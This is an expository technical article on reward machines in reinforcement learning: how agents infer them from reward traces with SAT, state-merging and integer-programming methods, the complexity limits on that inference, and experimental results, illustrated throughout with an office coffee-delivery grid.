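# Learning reward machines and task automata from an agent's experience

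## Reward machines and the problem of learning them

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that specifies the reward in a reinforcement learning task. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Most methods treat the reward as a black box, so the agent sees the number but not the rule that produces it. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) argued that this rule need not be hidden, because somebody has to program it anyway. If the programmer writes it as a small machine with visible stages, the agent can use those stages to learn faster. From 2019 on, several groups studied how an agent can infer the machine from experience when nobody provides it.

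### States, events and labels

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. S and A are finite sets of states and actions. The function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

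Even quite ordinary tasks can have rewards that break this rule. One example is the office grid from the 2018 paper, which later work keeps reusing. It has 9 by 12 cells, and the agent moves one cell at a time in the four compass directions. Some cells hold a coffee machine, one is the office, and several hold decorations that break if the agent steps on them. The agent must fetch coffee and then reach the office without stepping on a decoration. It receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The environment state is just the agent's position. When the agent steps onto the office cell from a given neighbouring cell, the state, action and next state are the same every time, but the reward is 1 if the agent has already picked up coffee and 0 if it has not. A reward like this, which depends on the history, is non-Markovian. An agent that learns one value per cell and action cannot represent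 it.

The repair begins with a fixed set P of propositions, which are yes-or-no high-level events such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". The office environment has eight propositions: coffee, mail, office, decoration, and four marked spots A, B, C and D. A labelling function L maps each environment step (s, a, s′) to its label, the set of propositions true at that step. Eight propositions allow 2⁸ = 256 labels, but each marked cell has only one mark, so only nine labels occur: the eight that contain a single proposition and the empty label {}.

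Each episode produces a trace, which consists of the sequence of labels and the sequence of rewards. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) write a trace as a pair (λ, ρ), where λ = ℓ₁…ℓₖ is the label sequence and ρ = r₁…rₖ is the reward sequence.

### The machine and its runs

A reward machine over P is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, δ, σ⟩, where U is a finite set of machine states and u₀ is the initial state. When the machine is in state u and reads label ℓ, the transition function δ(u, ℓ) gives the next machine state and the output function σ(u, ℓ) gives the reward for that step. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, call this a *simple* reward machine. Their general version outputs a reward function over environment states and actions instead of a number. They needed it for a simulated running robot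 that loses a little reward at every step for the force it applies to its joints. Xu and colleagues learn simple reward machines.

The machine for the coffee task has four states, here called start, carrying, delivered and broken. In start, a label containing coffee and no decoration moves the machine to carrying, and a label containing a decoration moves it to broken. In carrying, a label containing the office and no decoration moves it to delivered, and a label containing a decoration moves it to broken. Any other label leaves the state unchanged, and the machine never leaves delivered or broken. The reward is 1 for moving from carrying to delivered and 0 otherwise. The 2018 paper drew the machine in roughly this way. The 2020 version makes delivered and broken terminal, so the episode ends when the machine reaches either.

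To run the machine on a label sequence, start in u₀ and apply δ and σ to one label after another. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give a short successful episode. The agent begins next to a coffee machine, steps left onto it, steps back, and walks down twice to the office. The labels, counting one for the starting cell, are {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}. The machine passes through

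start → start → carrying → carrying → carrying → delivered

and pays 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. Suppose instead that the agent blunders into a decoration on the way, so that the labels are {}, {coffee}, {}, {decoration}. The run is then start → start → carrying → carrying → broken, every reward is 0, and no later visit to the office will earn anything. Visiting the office first is harmless by comparison. On {}, {office}, {coffee} the machine stays in start until the last label and then moves to carrying, with the delivery still to come.

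The machine state u now records all the history that matters for the reward, so pairing it with the environment state s removes the difficulty. From the pair (s, u), action a leads to (s′, u′) with probability p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)) and with probability 0 otherwise, and the reward for the step is σ(u, L(s, a, s′)). Neither expression depends on anything before the current pair, so the pairs form an ordinary MDP with a Markovian reward. The coffee task has only 216 such pairs, since there are 108 cells and two machine states in which the outcome is still undecided.

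A reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. With more states, the reward can also depend on the agent's history, but only through patterns that a finite set of regular expressions can describe, such as sequences, loops, alternatives and prohibitions. The machine can give a reward of 1 on the third coffee, but not a reward equal to the number of coffees so far, because a finite number of states cannot keep an unbounded count.

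### Q-learning for reward machines

Q-learning is a standard algorithm for MDPs. It keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the discounted future reward from taking action a in state s, and after each step it moves that estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward received plus γ times the best estimate at the next state. One could simply run it on the pairs (s, u). Toro Icarte and colleagues get more out of each step with Q-learning for reward machines (QRM). It keeps a separate value function for every machine state and, after a single environment step (s, a, s′) with label ℓ, updates all of them. For each u in U, with u′ = δ(u, ℓ):

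q(u, s, a) ← q(u, s, a) + α · [ σ(u, ℓ) + γ · max over a′ of q(u′, s′, a′) − q(u, s, a) ]

If the agent wanders into the office before it has any coffee, Q-learning on pairs learns only that going there doesn't help it find coffee. QRM also computes the reward of 1 that the same step would have produced had the machine been in carrying, and uses it to update the value function for carrying. By the time the agent first finds coffee, it has already learned something about how to get to the office.

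The borrowed experience is valid because the machine state does not affect how the agent moves through the building, so p(s′ | s, a) is the same for every u. Each update is therefore a proper Q-learning update on the MDP of pairs, and QRM converges to an optimal policy when it keeps a table entry for every state and action and continues to visit all of them. This guarantee does not hold when neural networks replace the tables.

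Hierarchical methods, which train a separate skill for each subgoal, have no such guarantee even when values are stored in tables. A skill trained to reach coffee as fast as possible heads for the nearest coffee machine, even when a slightly farther one is on the way to the office. In the 2018 experiments on four office tasks, QRM quickly learned to solve every task optimally, while the hierarchical methods settled on suboptimal routes. Q-learning on pairs had not found an optimal policy when training ended.

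The extra updates take computing time. Toro Icarte and colleagues report that, on a single office task, a variant that makes the same updates as QRM in the tabular case averaged 11.9 seconds, against 2.5 seconds for Q-learning on pairs. Sharing also helps little when experience gathered in one machine state is not useful for learning about another. When the simulated robot had to pass a chain of five checkpoints for one reward at the end, the shared updates did not reliably help.

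### What the learner sees, and the common loop

To update the value function for carrying while the machine is in start, the agent must compute the reward it would have received in carrying, which requires δ and σ. Xu and colleagues object that in many practical situations the agent does not have them. The relations between subtasks are often implicit, and even someone who knows the reward function may struggle to encode it as a machine. This is somewhat at odds with the original argument that a programmer wrote the reward and can therefore disclose it. Where that argument holds, learning the machine mostly saves labour, but learning becomes necessary when the agent can observe the reward and nobody can write down the rule behind it.

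In the basic learning problem, the agent has the vocabulary and the labelling function. As it acts, it sees environment states, labels and rewards, but not how many states the machine has, how they connect, or which one the machine is in. Ideally, the agent would learn a machine that *encodes* the reward function, meaning that for every possible trajectory its output on the labels equals the rewards. A finite sample of traces can only show the weaker property that a machine is *consistent*, meaning that it reproduces the rewards of every trace in the sample. Xu and colleagues look for a consistent machine with the fewest states, which is computationally hard to find.

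Even unlimited experience may not determine every detail of a reward machine. In the 2018 drawing of the coffee machine, the carrying state gives a reward of 1 for any label that contains the office, while the 2020 drawing also requires that the label contain no decoration. No cell is both an office and a decoration, so no episode in this building could distinguish the two machines.

Most methods share a loop, which Xu and colleagues set out in a simple form. The agent holds a hypothesis machine and runs QRM on it as though it were the true one. It updates the value function of the current machine state with the reward it receives, and those of the other states with the rewards the hypothesis predicts. After each episode, the agent compares the hypothesis's output on the labels with the observed rewards. If they differ, it stores the trace as a counterexample, infers a new smallest machine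 consistent with all stored traces, and resets its value functions. Otherwise, it continues with the same hypothesis.

In the office example, the loop might go as follows, leaving out empty labels. The first hypothesis has one state and always outputs a reward of 0. Eventually the agent happens to reach the coffee and then the office, and receives rewards of 0 and 1. The smallest machine that fits still has one state, but now outputs 1 at the office. The agent follows this hypothesis straight to the office and receives 0. It has now received both 1 and 0 for the label {office}, so one state is no longer enough. The next hypothesis has two states, with coffee leading from one to the other.

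The learned machine accounts for decorations only after the agent breaks some. If the episode continues after a breakage, as the 2018 machine allows, the agent can discover that neither going to the office alone nor getting coffee and then going to the office earns a reward. Those two traces, together with the earlier ones, require a third state. The learned machine stops growing there, one state short of the hand-drawn machine, because the delivered and broken states both give a reward of 0 forever and rewards alone provide no basis for separating them. Parac and colleagues' learner also observes whether an episode has reached the goal, hit a dead end or remained incomplete, and its machine must finish in an accepting state, a rejecting state or neither, respectively.

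The loop exposes some mistakes faster than others. If a hypothesis predicts too much reward, the agent pursues that reward and discovers the error. But if the hypothesis omits a reward, the agent has no reason to look for it and can find it only through random exploration. Xu and colleagues therefore rely on the agent taking a random action with some small probability at each step, which gives every attainable trajectory within the episode length a positive chance of occurring. That chance can be tiny, so their guarantee applies only in the limit of infinitely many episodes.

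### Three things to ask of a learned machine

The work described so far aims to reproduce the reward, which is enough for an agent that sees the full environment state. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, by Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2019, the same year as the work of Xu and colleagues), aims to learn a machine that serves as memory for an agent that cannot see everything. In one of the paper's test environments, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in. A machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever the event "ate a cookie" occurs reproduces the reward perfectly, but it is useless as memory because it doesn't record whether the agent has pressed the button or which room it has found empty.

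Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore search for a machine whose states help to predict which labels can come next. Their loop now starts a new search when a label falls outside the current machine's predictions, even if the reward was as expected.

Reward machines can also be learned from an expert's demonstrations. In this problem, known as inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches someone who already performs the task well and tries to infer what they are trying to achieve. In their 2020 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues suggested that a person could specify the machine's states and transitions, and the reward function of each state could be learned from demonstrations. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also applies reward machines to this problem. Demonstrations alone contain no rewards that could contradict a hypothesis, so the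 learner has no counterexamples in the sense used above and has to judge a machine by whether the expert's behaviour would make sense under it.

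## What a finite set of traces can determine

A learner can check its machine only against traces that an agent has produced, and many different machines usually fit them. A(λ) denotes the sequence of rewards that a machine A outputs on a label sequence λ. A machine is consistent if A(λ) = ρ for every trace (λ, ρ) in the sample, and a consistent machine is minimal if no other consistent machine has fewer states. Both properties depend on the sample, so a machine can lose them when a new trace is added.

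A can be equivalent to the true machine B in two further senses. They are equivalent on all label sequences if A(λ) = B(λ) for every finite label sequence λ, including sequences that could never occur in the environment. A label sequence is attainable if it is produced by some trajectory in which every step has positive probability. A and B are equivalent on attainable label sequences if they agree on all of those, which is a weaker condition.

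An agent's experience can establish only this weaker equivalence. Every trace an agent records has an attainable label sequence, so if two machines agree on all of these, any trace that fits one also fits the other, however long the agent explores. If they disagree on an attainable sequence, some run of actions can produce it and reveal any machine that is wrong. For example, in one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a car has to obey right-of-way rules on a small map. In a typical run, the learner finished with a machine that differed from the one defining the task but agreed with it on every attainable label sequence.

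### Two traces, sixteen machines

Take the coffee task again, and shorten {coffee} to c and {office} to o. The traces below leave out empty labels, on the assumption that an empty label pays nothing and does not change the machine's state. Suppose the agent has collected two traces:

c, o pays 0, 1

o pays 0

As before, the two different rewards for o rule out a one-state machine, and c must lead to a second state, because otherwise o would have the same reward in both traces. We call the two states start and carrying. Two states and two labels give four transitions, each with a reward and a next state, so the machine has eight entries, and the sample fixes four of them.

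| State | Label | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | c | 0 | carrying |
| start | o | 0 | free |
| carrying | c | free | free |
| carrying | o | 1 | free |

If rewards can only be 0 or 1, each free entry has two possible values, so 2⁴ = 16 of the 2⁸ = 256 machines are consistent. All sixteen are minimal, and any two give different rewards on some label sequence.

Consider the transition on o from start. If it loops back to start, an early visit to the office is harmless. If it leads to carrying, the machine treats that visit as a substitute for coffee and pays 1 for the next one. A third trace settles the matter:

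o, o pays 0, 0

Eight of the sixteen machines would have given a reward of 1 on the second o, so they are ruled out. The trace c, c, o with rewards 0, 0, 1 then fixes both entries for a second coffee. The two remaining machines differ only in which state they enter after delivery. If the episode ends on delivery, no label follows and the agent can never tell them apart. If it continues, the trace c, o, o with rewards 0, 1, 0 leaves only the machine that returns to start. The trace c, o, c, o with rewards 0, 1, 0, 0 then rules out that machine too, which shows that two states are too few.

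Other entries stay undetermined whatever the agent does, because no cell in the building has two marks. From start, the label {coffee, office} might lead to carrying, give a reward of 1 immediately, or do nothing, and no episode could show which. The same is true of every label that never occurs, so 247 of the 256 transitions out of each state are undetermined. A person who writes the machine by hand fills these in almost without noticing, with a condition such as "coffee and no decoration". One of the learners that Xu and colleagues tested sends transitions it has never seen to a sink state with an arbitrary fixed reward. Either choice works in this building but could be wrong in one with a coffee machine inside the office, where {coffee, office} would occur.

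### Samples that force the right answer

The traces above quickly ruled out candidate machines because each one tested something specific. A characteristic sample generalizes this idea. For a given target machine and learning algorithm, it is a finite set of correct traces such that the algorithm returns the target whenever its data include the set, whatever other correct traces they contain.

The usual theory concerns deterministic finite automata (DFAs), which accept or reject a whole sequence instead of giving a reward at each step. De la Higuera (1997), in *Characteristic Sets for Polynomial Grammatical Inference*, studied a strict requirement proposed by Gold, that the total length of the sample be polynomial in the size of the automaton. DFAs meet this requirement. *Passive Learning of Regular Data Languages in Polynomial Time and Data* recounts that an algorithm called RPNI always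 returns a consistent DFA in polynomial time, and that every target DFA has a characteristic sample of polynomial size from which RPNI returns the target itself. De la Higuera proved that nondeterministic automata, which can have several next states for the same label, do not meet the requirement.

For a learner that returns a minimal reward machine, one can build such a sample directly. It uses a short label sequence that reaches each state, and a few test sequences whose rewards distinguish every pair of states. For each combination of state, label and test, it includes a trace made of the sequence that reaches the state, then the label, then the test. In the two-state coffee machine, the empty sequence reaches start, (c) reaches carrying, and the single test (o) distinguishes them. The four traces are therefore (c, o), (o, o), (c, c, o) and (c, o, o), and their rewards determine all eight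 entries. Adding decorations and a third state for finished or ruined episodes gives 3 × 9 = 27 transitions over the nine labels that occur. The two tests (o) and (c, o) distinguish the three states, so 54 traces of at most four labels are enough.

That is a small number, but the classical theory assumes the strings are supplied, whereas here the agent has to generate each one by acting in the environment. It must reach each machine state, trigger each label from there, and continue long enough to show which state the machine moved to. Many of these episodes, such as going back for a second coffee or visiting the office twice empty-handed, don't help the agent earn reward, so it produces them only through random exploration. Some of the required traces may also be unattainable, such as c, o, o when the episode ends on delivery. In that case no sample can determine the exact target, and the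 learner can at best find a machine that is equivalent to it on attainable sequences.

### How hard the search is

Finding the smallest machine consistent with a given set of traces is computationally hard. Gold showed in 1978 that deciding whether a sample has a consistent machine with at most k states is NP-complete. Checking a proposed machine is easy, since one can run it on every trace, but no known algorithm always answers the question in time polynomial in the size of the sample. Such an algorithm would prove that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check can also be solved quickly, and most computer scientists believe this is false.

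Gold's samples recorded only the output on the last step of each sequence. A reward trace has an output at every step, but this extra information does not make the search easier in the worst case. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, proved that the problem stays NP-complete for machines with an output at every step, even if the sample is a single run with two possible labels and two possible outputs.

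Their proof builds on a simpler one by Zhang, which starts from graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by edges, and the problem is to give each point one of K colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. This is already NP-complete for K = 3. To turn a colouring problem into a reward machine problem, introduce one label for every point and one for every edge. For an edge e between points v and w, put two traces in the sample:

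v, e pays 0, 1

w, e pays 0, 0

The label e gives different rewards in the two traces, so v and w must lead to different states, just as coffee had to lead out of the start state in the earlier sample. The state that a point leads to is therefore its colour. Any consistent machine with K states gives a valid colouring, and any valid colouring with K colours gives such a machine. Three points that are all joined to each other produce six traces and require three states. A fast method for finding smallest machines would therefore also colour graphs quickly.

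Finding a fairly small consistent machine, rather than the smallest, is also hard in general. Pitt and Warmuth (1993), in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial*, proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent DFA with fewer than optᵏ states, where opt is the size of the smallest one and k is any constant. This holds even with a two-symbol alphabet, and even if the algorithm may return a nondeterministic automaton or a regular expression instead. Dumitru and colleagues extended the result to samples of several runs with an output at every step, but left the single-run case open.

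These theorems limit how small a hypothesis an algorithm can find, not how well it can predict. Pitt and Warmuth point out that their theorem does not show DFAs to be unlearnable. Their proof uses a special, counter-like kind of automaton, and other methods can efficiently predict whether such an automaton accepts a new sequence.

*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) addresses prediction itself. The learner receives random examples from an unknown distribution and has to classify new ones, and its hypothesis can be any program that runs in polynomial time. Kearns and Valiant compare this learner to an eavesdropper on a channel with public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt messages with the public key, so the eavesdropper can produce as many examples of ciphertexts and their decryptions as she likes. If she could learn the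 decryption function from those examples, the cipher would be insecure. Kearns and Valiant modified such functions so that finite automata could represent them. An efficient learner for automata would therefore break the RSA cryptosystem, even if its predictions were only slightly better than guesses. The conclusion that learning automata is hard thus depends on the assumption that the cryptosystems are secure, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Training a neural network instead of inferring an automaton does not avoid this difficulty, because the argument does not depend on the form of the hypothesis.

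### Whether the hardness matters for task automata

These theorems do not seem to apply to hand-written task automata, which tend to have only a few states, because all the proofs need something to grow without limit. If the numbers of states, labels and reward values are fixed, there are finitely many machines, and a program could try them all in time proportional to the size of the sample. But there can still be too many to try in practice. A machine with n states, m labels and r possible rewards can take (n·r)^(n·m) forms. For the office task, with three states, nine labels and two rewards, that is 6²⁷, or about 10²¹.

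Even with few states, the problem can still be hard in the worst case if the vocabulary can grow. Pitt and Warmuth report a result by Angluin that it is NP-hard to decide whether even a two-state DFA fits the data. The same holds for reward machines, since the colouring construction with K = 3 involves only three states and all the difficulty comes from the number of labels. Because p propositions allow 2ᵖ labels, a large vocabulary is probably a bigger concern when setting up a learning problem than a task with many stages.

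The proofs also rely on traces chosen to leave awkward gaps. The problem is easy without gaps, and Pitt and Warmuth cite a polynomial-time algorithm by Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin for samples that contain every sequence up to some length. But Angluin showed that the problem becomes hard again when even a small fraction of the sequences is missing. An agent in the office would need 9⁴ = 6,561 traces to cover every sequence of four labels, and many of those sequences are unattainable, so the easy case rarely applies. Exploration may still produce easier samples than those in the proofs, and running times are better evidence on this than theorems. Xu and colleagues use a solver for logical constraints to do the search and report that this does not scale to large problems.

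Pitt and Warmuth's result has little bearing on small machines. Their theorem shows that algorithms fail even when they are allowed to perform badly on any sample whose smallest consistent machine is below some constant size. This leaves open whether a practical method can come within a state or two of a four-state minimum. The automata in Kearns and Valiant's proof have to be large enough to carry out part of a decryption, and nobody writes tasks like that. Their learner is also passive, whereas an agent can choose what to try, and learners that can ask the right kinds of questions identify automata in polynomial time.

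### Whether the smallest machine is the right one

Xu and colleagues describe their preference for the smallest consistent machine as a form of Occam's razor, and their convergence proof depends on it. Each counterexample enlarges the sample, so the smallest consistent machine can only stay the same size or grow, and it never grows larger than the true machine, which is consistent with every trace. A rejected hypothesis cannot come back, because the trace that refuted it stays in the sample. Only finitely many machines are no larger than the true one, so the hypothesis eventually stops changing. If episodes are long enough, the final hypothesis must agree with the true machine on all attainable sequences, since otherwise exploration would eventually find another counterexample.

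This proof also works if the learner lists all machines in any fixed order and always picks the first consistent one, because only finitely many machines come before the true one. The proof is therefore not evidence that small machines are more likely to be true. Ordering them from small to large is convenient for people who expect their tasks to be simple.

A small machine that fits many traces is also unlikely to fit by luck, if the traces are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Call a machine bad if it gets the rewards wrong in more than 10% of episodes. A particular bad machine fits m traces with probability below 0.9ᵐ, so the probability that any bad machine among N candidates fits them all is below N·0.9ᵐ. For the 10²¹ candidates in the office example, about 490 traces bring this bound under 5%. However, the same bound holds for any 10²¹ machines chosen in advance, small or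 not. The traces in the learning loop also don't come from a fixed distribution, because the agent behaves differently each time its hypothesis changes.

Preferring small machines often leaves more than one candidate, as with the sixteen above. It can also mislead when rewards are rare. Radu (2025), in the bachelor's thesis *A theoretical analysis of optimal and heuristic methods for DFA learning*, notes that if all examples are accepted, or all are rejected, the smallest consistent DFA has one state. An agent is in this position until it sees its first reward, which may take most of its training.

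Radu also shows that, contrary to common belief, methods that find the smallest automaton do not always need less data than heuristics. For one simple language, both kinds of method need two examples. For another, he constructs a heuristic whose initial guess is the correct automaton. It needs only one example, while a smallest-automaton method needs at least two. Although this heuristic is contrived, it shows that a learner with good prior knowledge of the task can need fewer examples than one that only prefers fewer states.

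A more serious problem arises when the environment's layout forces the agent to complete part of the task. Suppose the only way into the office led across the cell with the coffee machine. If we ignore decorations, the agent would always have coffee when it reached the office. If episodes also end on delivery, a one-state machine that gives a reward of 1 at the office would reproduce every reward. A learner that looks for the smallest machine would return this one, and no trace from that building could contradict it. In a building where a second door gave a shorter route to the office, an agent trained on the learned machine would take that route and arrive without the coffee.

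## Finding the smallest machine that fits the traces

Xu and colleagues call their method joint inference of reward machines and policies (JIRP). Whenever the current hypothesis fails, JIRP infers a new machine consistent with the stored traces. This step is passive inference, because it uses only the traces it is given. Xu and colleagues give one version that always finds a smallest machine but can be very slow, and a faster one that may return a larger machine than necessary.

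### Writing the search as a formula

The exact version uses a SAT solver, a program that takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. For a sample X and a number k, the learner builds a formula that has a solution exactly when some machine with k states is consistent with X. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out an encoding of this kind in a correctness proof. It has three groups of variables:

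- d(p, ℓ, q) is true if the machine moves from state p to state q on label ℓ.
- o(p, ℓ, r) is true if the machine pays reward r on label ℓ in state p.
- x(λ, q) is true if the machine is in state q after reading λ. Here λ is a prefix, meaning an initial part of some label sequence in the sample, and the empty sequence ε counts as one.

The formula then requires all of the following:

1. For every p and ℓ, exactly one d(p, ℓ, q) and exactly one o(p, ℓ, r) are true, which makes the machine deterministic.
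2. x(ε, q) is true for the initial state and false for every other state.
3. If x(λ, p) and d(p, ℓ, q) are true, then x(λℓ, q) is true, for every prefix λℓ.
4. If x(λ, p) is true, then o(p, ℓ, r) is true, for every prefix λℓ whose last reward in the sample is r.

In the two coffee traces from the previous section, c, o gives rewards 0, 1 and o gives reward 0. Their prefixes are ε, c, co and o. With k = 1, the machine is in its only state after every prefix. Rule 4 then requires it to output reward 1 on o because of the first trace and reward 0 on o because of the second, which rule 1 forbids. The solver therefore reports that no solution exists.

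With k = 2 there are 24 variables, eight in each group. The rules force the same four entries as in the previous section and leave the other four free, so the solver returns whichever of the sixteen consistent machines it finds first.

The learner starts with k = 1 and adds one state at a time until it finds a machine that fits the sample. Each failure proves that no machine of that size fits, so the first success is minimal. The learner can instead find the smallest workable k by binary search. The search always ends if the same label sequence never appears with different rewards, because a machine with one state per prefix then fits the sample. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where no value of k works, because an agent with mistaken beliefs about labels sees the same label sequence earn a reward on one walk and nothing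 on another.

Each new prefix adds k variables and k² instances of rule 3 to the formula, so a single 1,000-step episode and a four-state machine can produce 4,000 variables and 16,000 implications. Because the problem is NP-complete, the solver may also take exponential time on a formula of moderate size.

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) keeps this scheme but replaces the label on each transition with a guard φ, a condition on the observed environment state. The variables become d(p, φ, q) for transitions and x(e, t, p) for the machine's state at time t of episode e, and the output variable holds the reward itself. Determinism now requires each observed state to satisfy exactly one outgoing guard.

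### Merging states

To handle larger samples, Xu and colleagues adapt RPNI, the polynomial-time algorithm for finite automata from the previous section. Their version, RPNI-RM, first builds a tree with one state for each prefix of the traces. The tree reproduces every trace but has no other transitions. RPNI-RM then tries to merge pairs of states. If two merged states both have a transition on the same label, their successors must also merge to keep the machine deterministic. The algorithm keeps a merge if the result still fits the sample and undoes it otherwise.

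On the coffee traces, the tree has the states ε, c, o and co. Taking shorter prefixes first, the merges go as follows:

1. Merge c with ε. The combined state would have to pay both 1 and 0 for o, so RPNI-RM undoes the merge.
2. Merge o with ε. Nothing follows o in the sample, so no conflict can arise and the merge stands. An early visit to the office now loops back to start.
3. Merge co with ε. Nothing follows co either, so delivery now returns the machine to start.

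The two remaining states, ε and c, correspond to start and carrying. The transition for a second coffee is missing because the sample never shows one. RPNI-RM sends this transition to the sink state, so the final machine has three states when two would be enough. If the sink's reward is 0, an agent that relies on the machine will act as if no reward can follow a second coffee. It can discover the mistake only by taking a second coffee and then reaching the office.

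Even without the sink, the result can be larger than necessary, because RPNI-RM never undoes a merge it has kept. For example, apply the graph-colouring construction from the previous section to four points in a row, 1–2–3–4, with an edge between neighbours. Two colours are enough, one for points 1 and 3 and another for points 2 and 4, so a machine with two states is consistent with the six traces that encode this graph. Suppose RPNI-RM considers the points in the order 1, 4, 2, 3. It merges 1 with the initial state, and then 4 as well, since no edge joins 1 and 4. Point 2 conflicts with 1, so it needs a second state. Point 3 conflicts with 4 in the first state and with 2 in the second, so it needs a third.

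A larger machine gives the agent more value functions to learn. Without guaranteed minimality, the convergence proof also fails, because it relies on no hypothesis being larger than the true machine. RPNI returns the right automaton once its data include a characteristic sample, but JIRP stores only the traces that some hypothesis got wrong, and these may not include such a sample. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't hold for RPNI-RM but report that policies usually still converge to optimal ones.

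### Batches and reused values

JIRP collects counterexamples for N episodes and then infers one new machine from the whole batch, because running the inference procedure after every counterexample would take a lot of computation. As a result, the agent may spend up to N episodes training on a hypothesis that a counterexample has already refuted.

The basic loop also discards all value functions when the machine changes. Xu and colleagues keep some of them by comparing the states of the old and new machines. Two states are equivalent if, starting from them, the two machines give the same rewards on every label sequence. Equivalent states therefore have the same optimal values, so JIRP copies the value function from the old state to the new one.

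This test is strict. Suppose the old hypothesis had one state and gave a reward of 1 for every visit to the office. If the new machine stays in the carrying state after a delivery and further coffee has no effect, the carrying state is equivalent to the old state, and the agent keeps what it has learned about reaching the office. But if delivery returns the machine to the start state, as in the machine that RPNI-RM found above, the two states give different rewards for a second visit. JIRP then copies nothing, even though the route to the first delivery is still useful.

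### How long an episode has to be

With the exact learner, JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 as the number of episodes goes to infinity, provided that each episode can last at least

2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1

steps. Here |M| is the number of environment states and |A| is the number of states in the true machine. Batching and value transfer preserve this guarantee, which applies to values stored in tables.

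As the previous section explained, the hypotheses never have more states than the true machine and never repeat, so they eventually stop changing. The length condition ensures that a counterexample would still turn up if the final hypothesis were wrong. To derive it, Xu and colleagues turn each reward machine into a finite automaton that accepts a sequence of label-reward pairs if the machine would produce those rewards. This takes |A| + 1 states, including one for wrong rewards. They also build a deterministic automaton that accepts exactly the attainable label sequences. It can have 2^|M| states, because it may need one for every set of cells the agent could be in. Combining the two automata gives one with at most 2^|M| · (|A| + 1) states for the true machine, and the same bound holds for the hypothesis. If two deterministic automata accept different sequences, they disagree on one no longer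 than the sum of their sizes minus one, which gives the formula in the length condition.

For the office, with 108 cells and a four-state machine, the condition requires episodes of 2¹⁰⁹ · 5 − 1 steps, or about 3 × 10³³, while the episodes in the experiment lasted 1,000 steps.

That gap comes more from the proof than from the method, because the proof tracks sets of cells when a counterexample needs only one trajectory. A shortest trajectory that exposes a disagreement never repeats the same combination of agent's cell, hypothesis's state and true machine's state, since cutting out the loop between the two visits would make it shorter. Its length is therefore at most |M| · |A|², which is 108 · 16 = 1,728 steps for four machine states. For the three-state machine that already reproduces the coffee rewards, the bound is 972 steps, just within the 1,000-step episode. Episode length is thus not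 a serious obstacle in the office, although the agent may still take very long to find the right trajectory by random exploration.

### Three test environments

Xu and colleagues ran all their experiments with RPNI, so the theorem does not cover those experiments. They compared JIRP with two baselines. The first was Q-learning with one bit per label added to the environment state, recording whether the agent had encountered that label. The second was a hierarchical method in which a controller chooses the next label to reach and neural networks choose the individual actions. The reported curves average ten runs.

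In the vehicle environment, a car must drive from A to B on a small map. It must stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection it reaches from an ordinary road, and it must not stop on a priority road. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching B without a violation and 0 otherwise. With 100-step episodes and batches of 100 episodes, JIRP converged to optimal policies within 100,000 training steps, while the rewards of both baselines stayed near zero for up to two million steps. The bits probably could not help much, because they record that the car has stopped somewhere but not whether it stopped at the current intersection or for how long.

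The office experiment used four tasks, one of which required visiting the office, the coffee machine, the office again and then the mail. On each move, the agent had a 5% chance of slipping to each of two adjacent cells, and each batch covered 30 episodes. JIRP converged within 150,000 steps, while the baselines reached only 60% of the optimal average reward in 200,000. The last environment was a 21 by 21 grid modelled on Minecraft, where the agent had to make a plank, a stick, a bow or a bridge by collecting materials and using tools in the right order. JIRP needed up to 400,000 steps. The baselines reached 50% of the optimum in 600,000 steps according to the results section, though the paper's introduction gives 60%.

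These results show that the agent benefits from a memory suited to the task, which neither baseline had. They do not show how much the inference procedure itself contributed, because Xu and colleagues did not compare their method with the exact learner or with QRM given the true machine.

### Integer programming

An integer linear programming solver can also do this search, by choosing whole-number values that minimise a linear function under linear constraints. Hyde and Santos (2024) use one in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, without a vocabulary or a labelling function. Their learner treats each environment step (s, a, s′) as a separate symbol and looks for reward conflicts, where the same step has given different rewards. For example, stepping onto the office cell gives different rewards with and without coffee.

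For a machine with K states, every step of every trace gets K² variables, one for each pair of machine states i and j. A variable equals 1 if the machine moves from i to j at that step and 0 otherwise. The constraints are as follows:

- Each step has exactly one variable equal to 1.
- Every trace starts in the initial machine state, and each step starts in the machine state where the previous one ended.
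- The same environment step taken in the same machine state always leads to the same next machine state.
- The same environment step with the same i and j always pays the same reward.

The number of states, K, starts at 2 and rises when the solver finds no solution. Among machines with K states, the solver picks one with the fewest triggers, which are environment steps that change the machine state. Minimizing triggers settles some choices that the SAT formula leaves open. In the coffee sample, an early office visit would leave the machine in its start state, because moving to another state would add a trigger.

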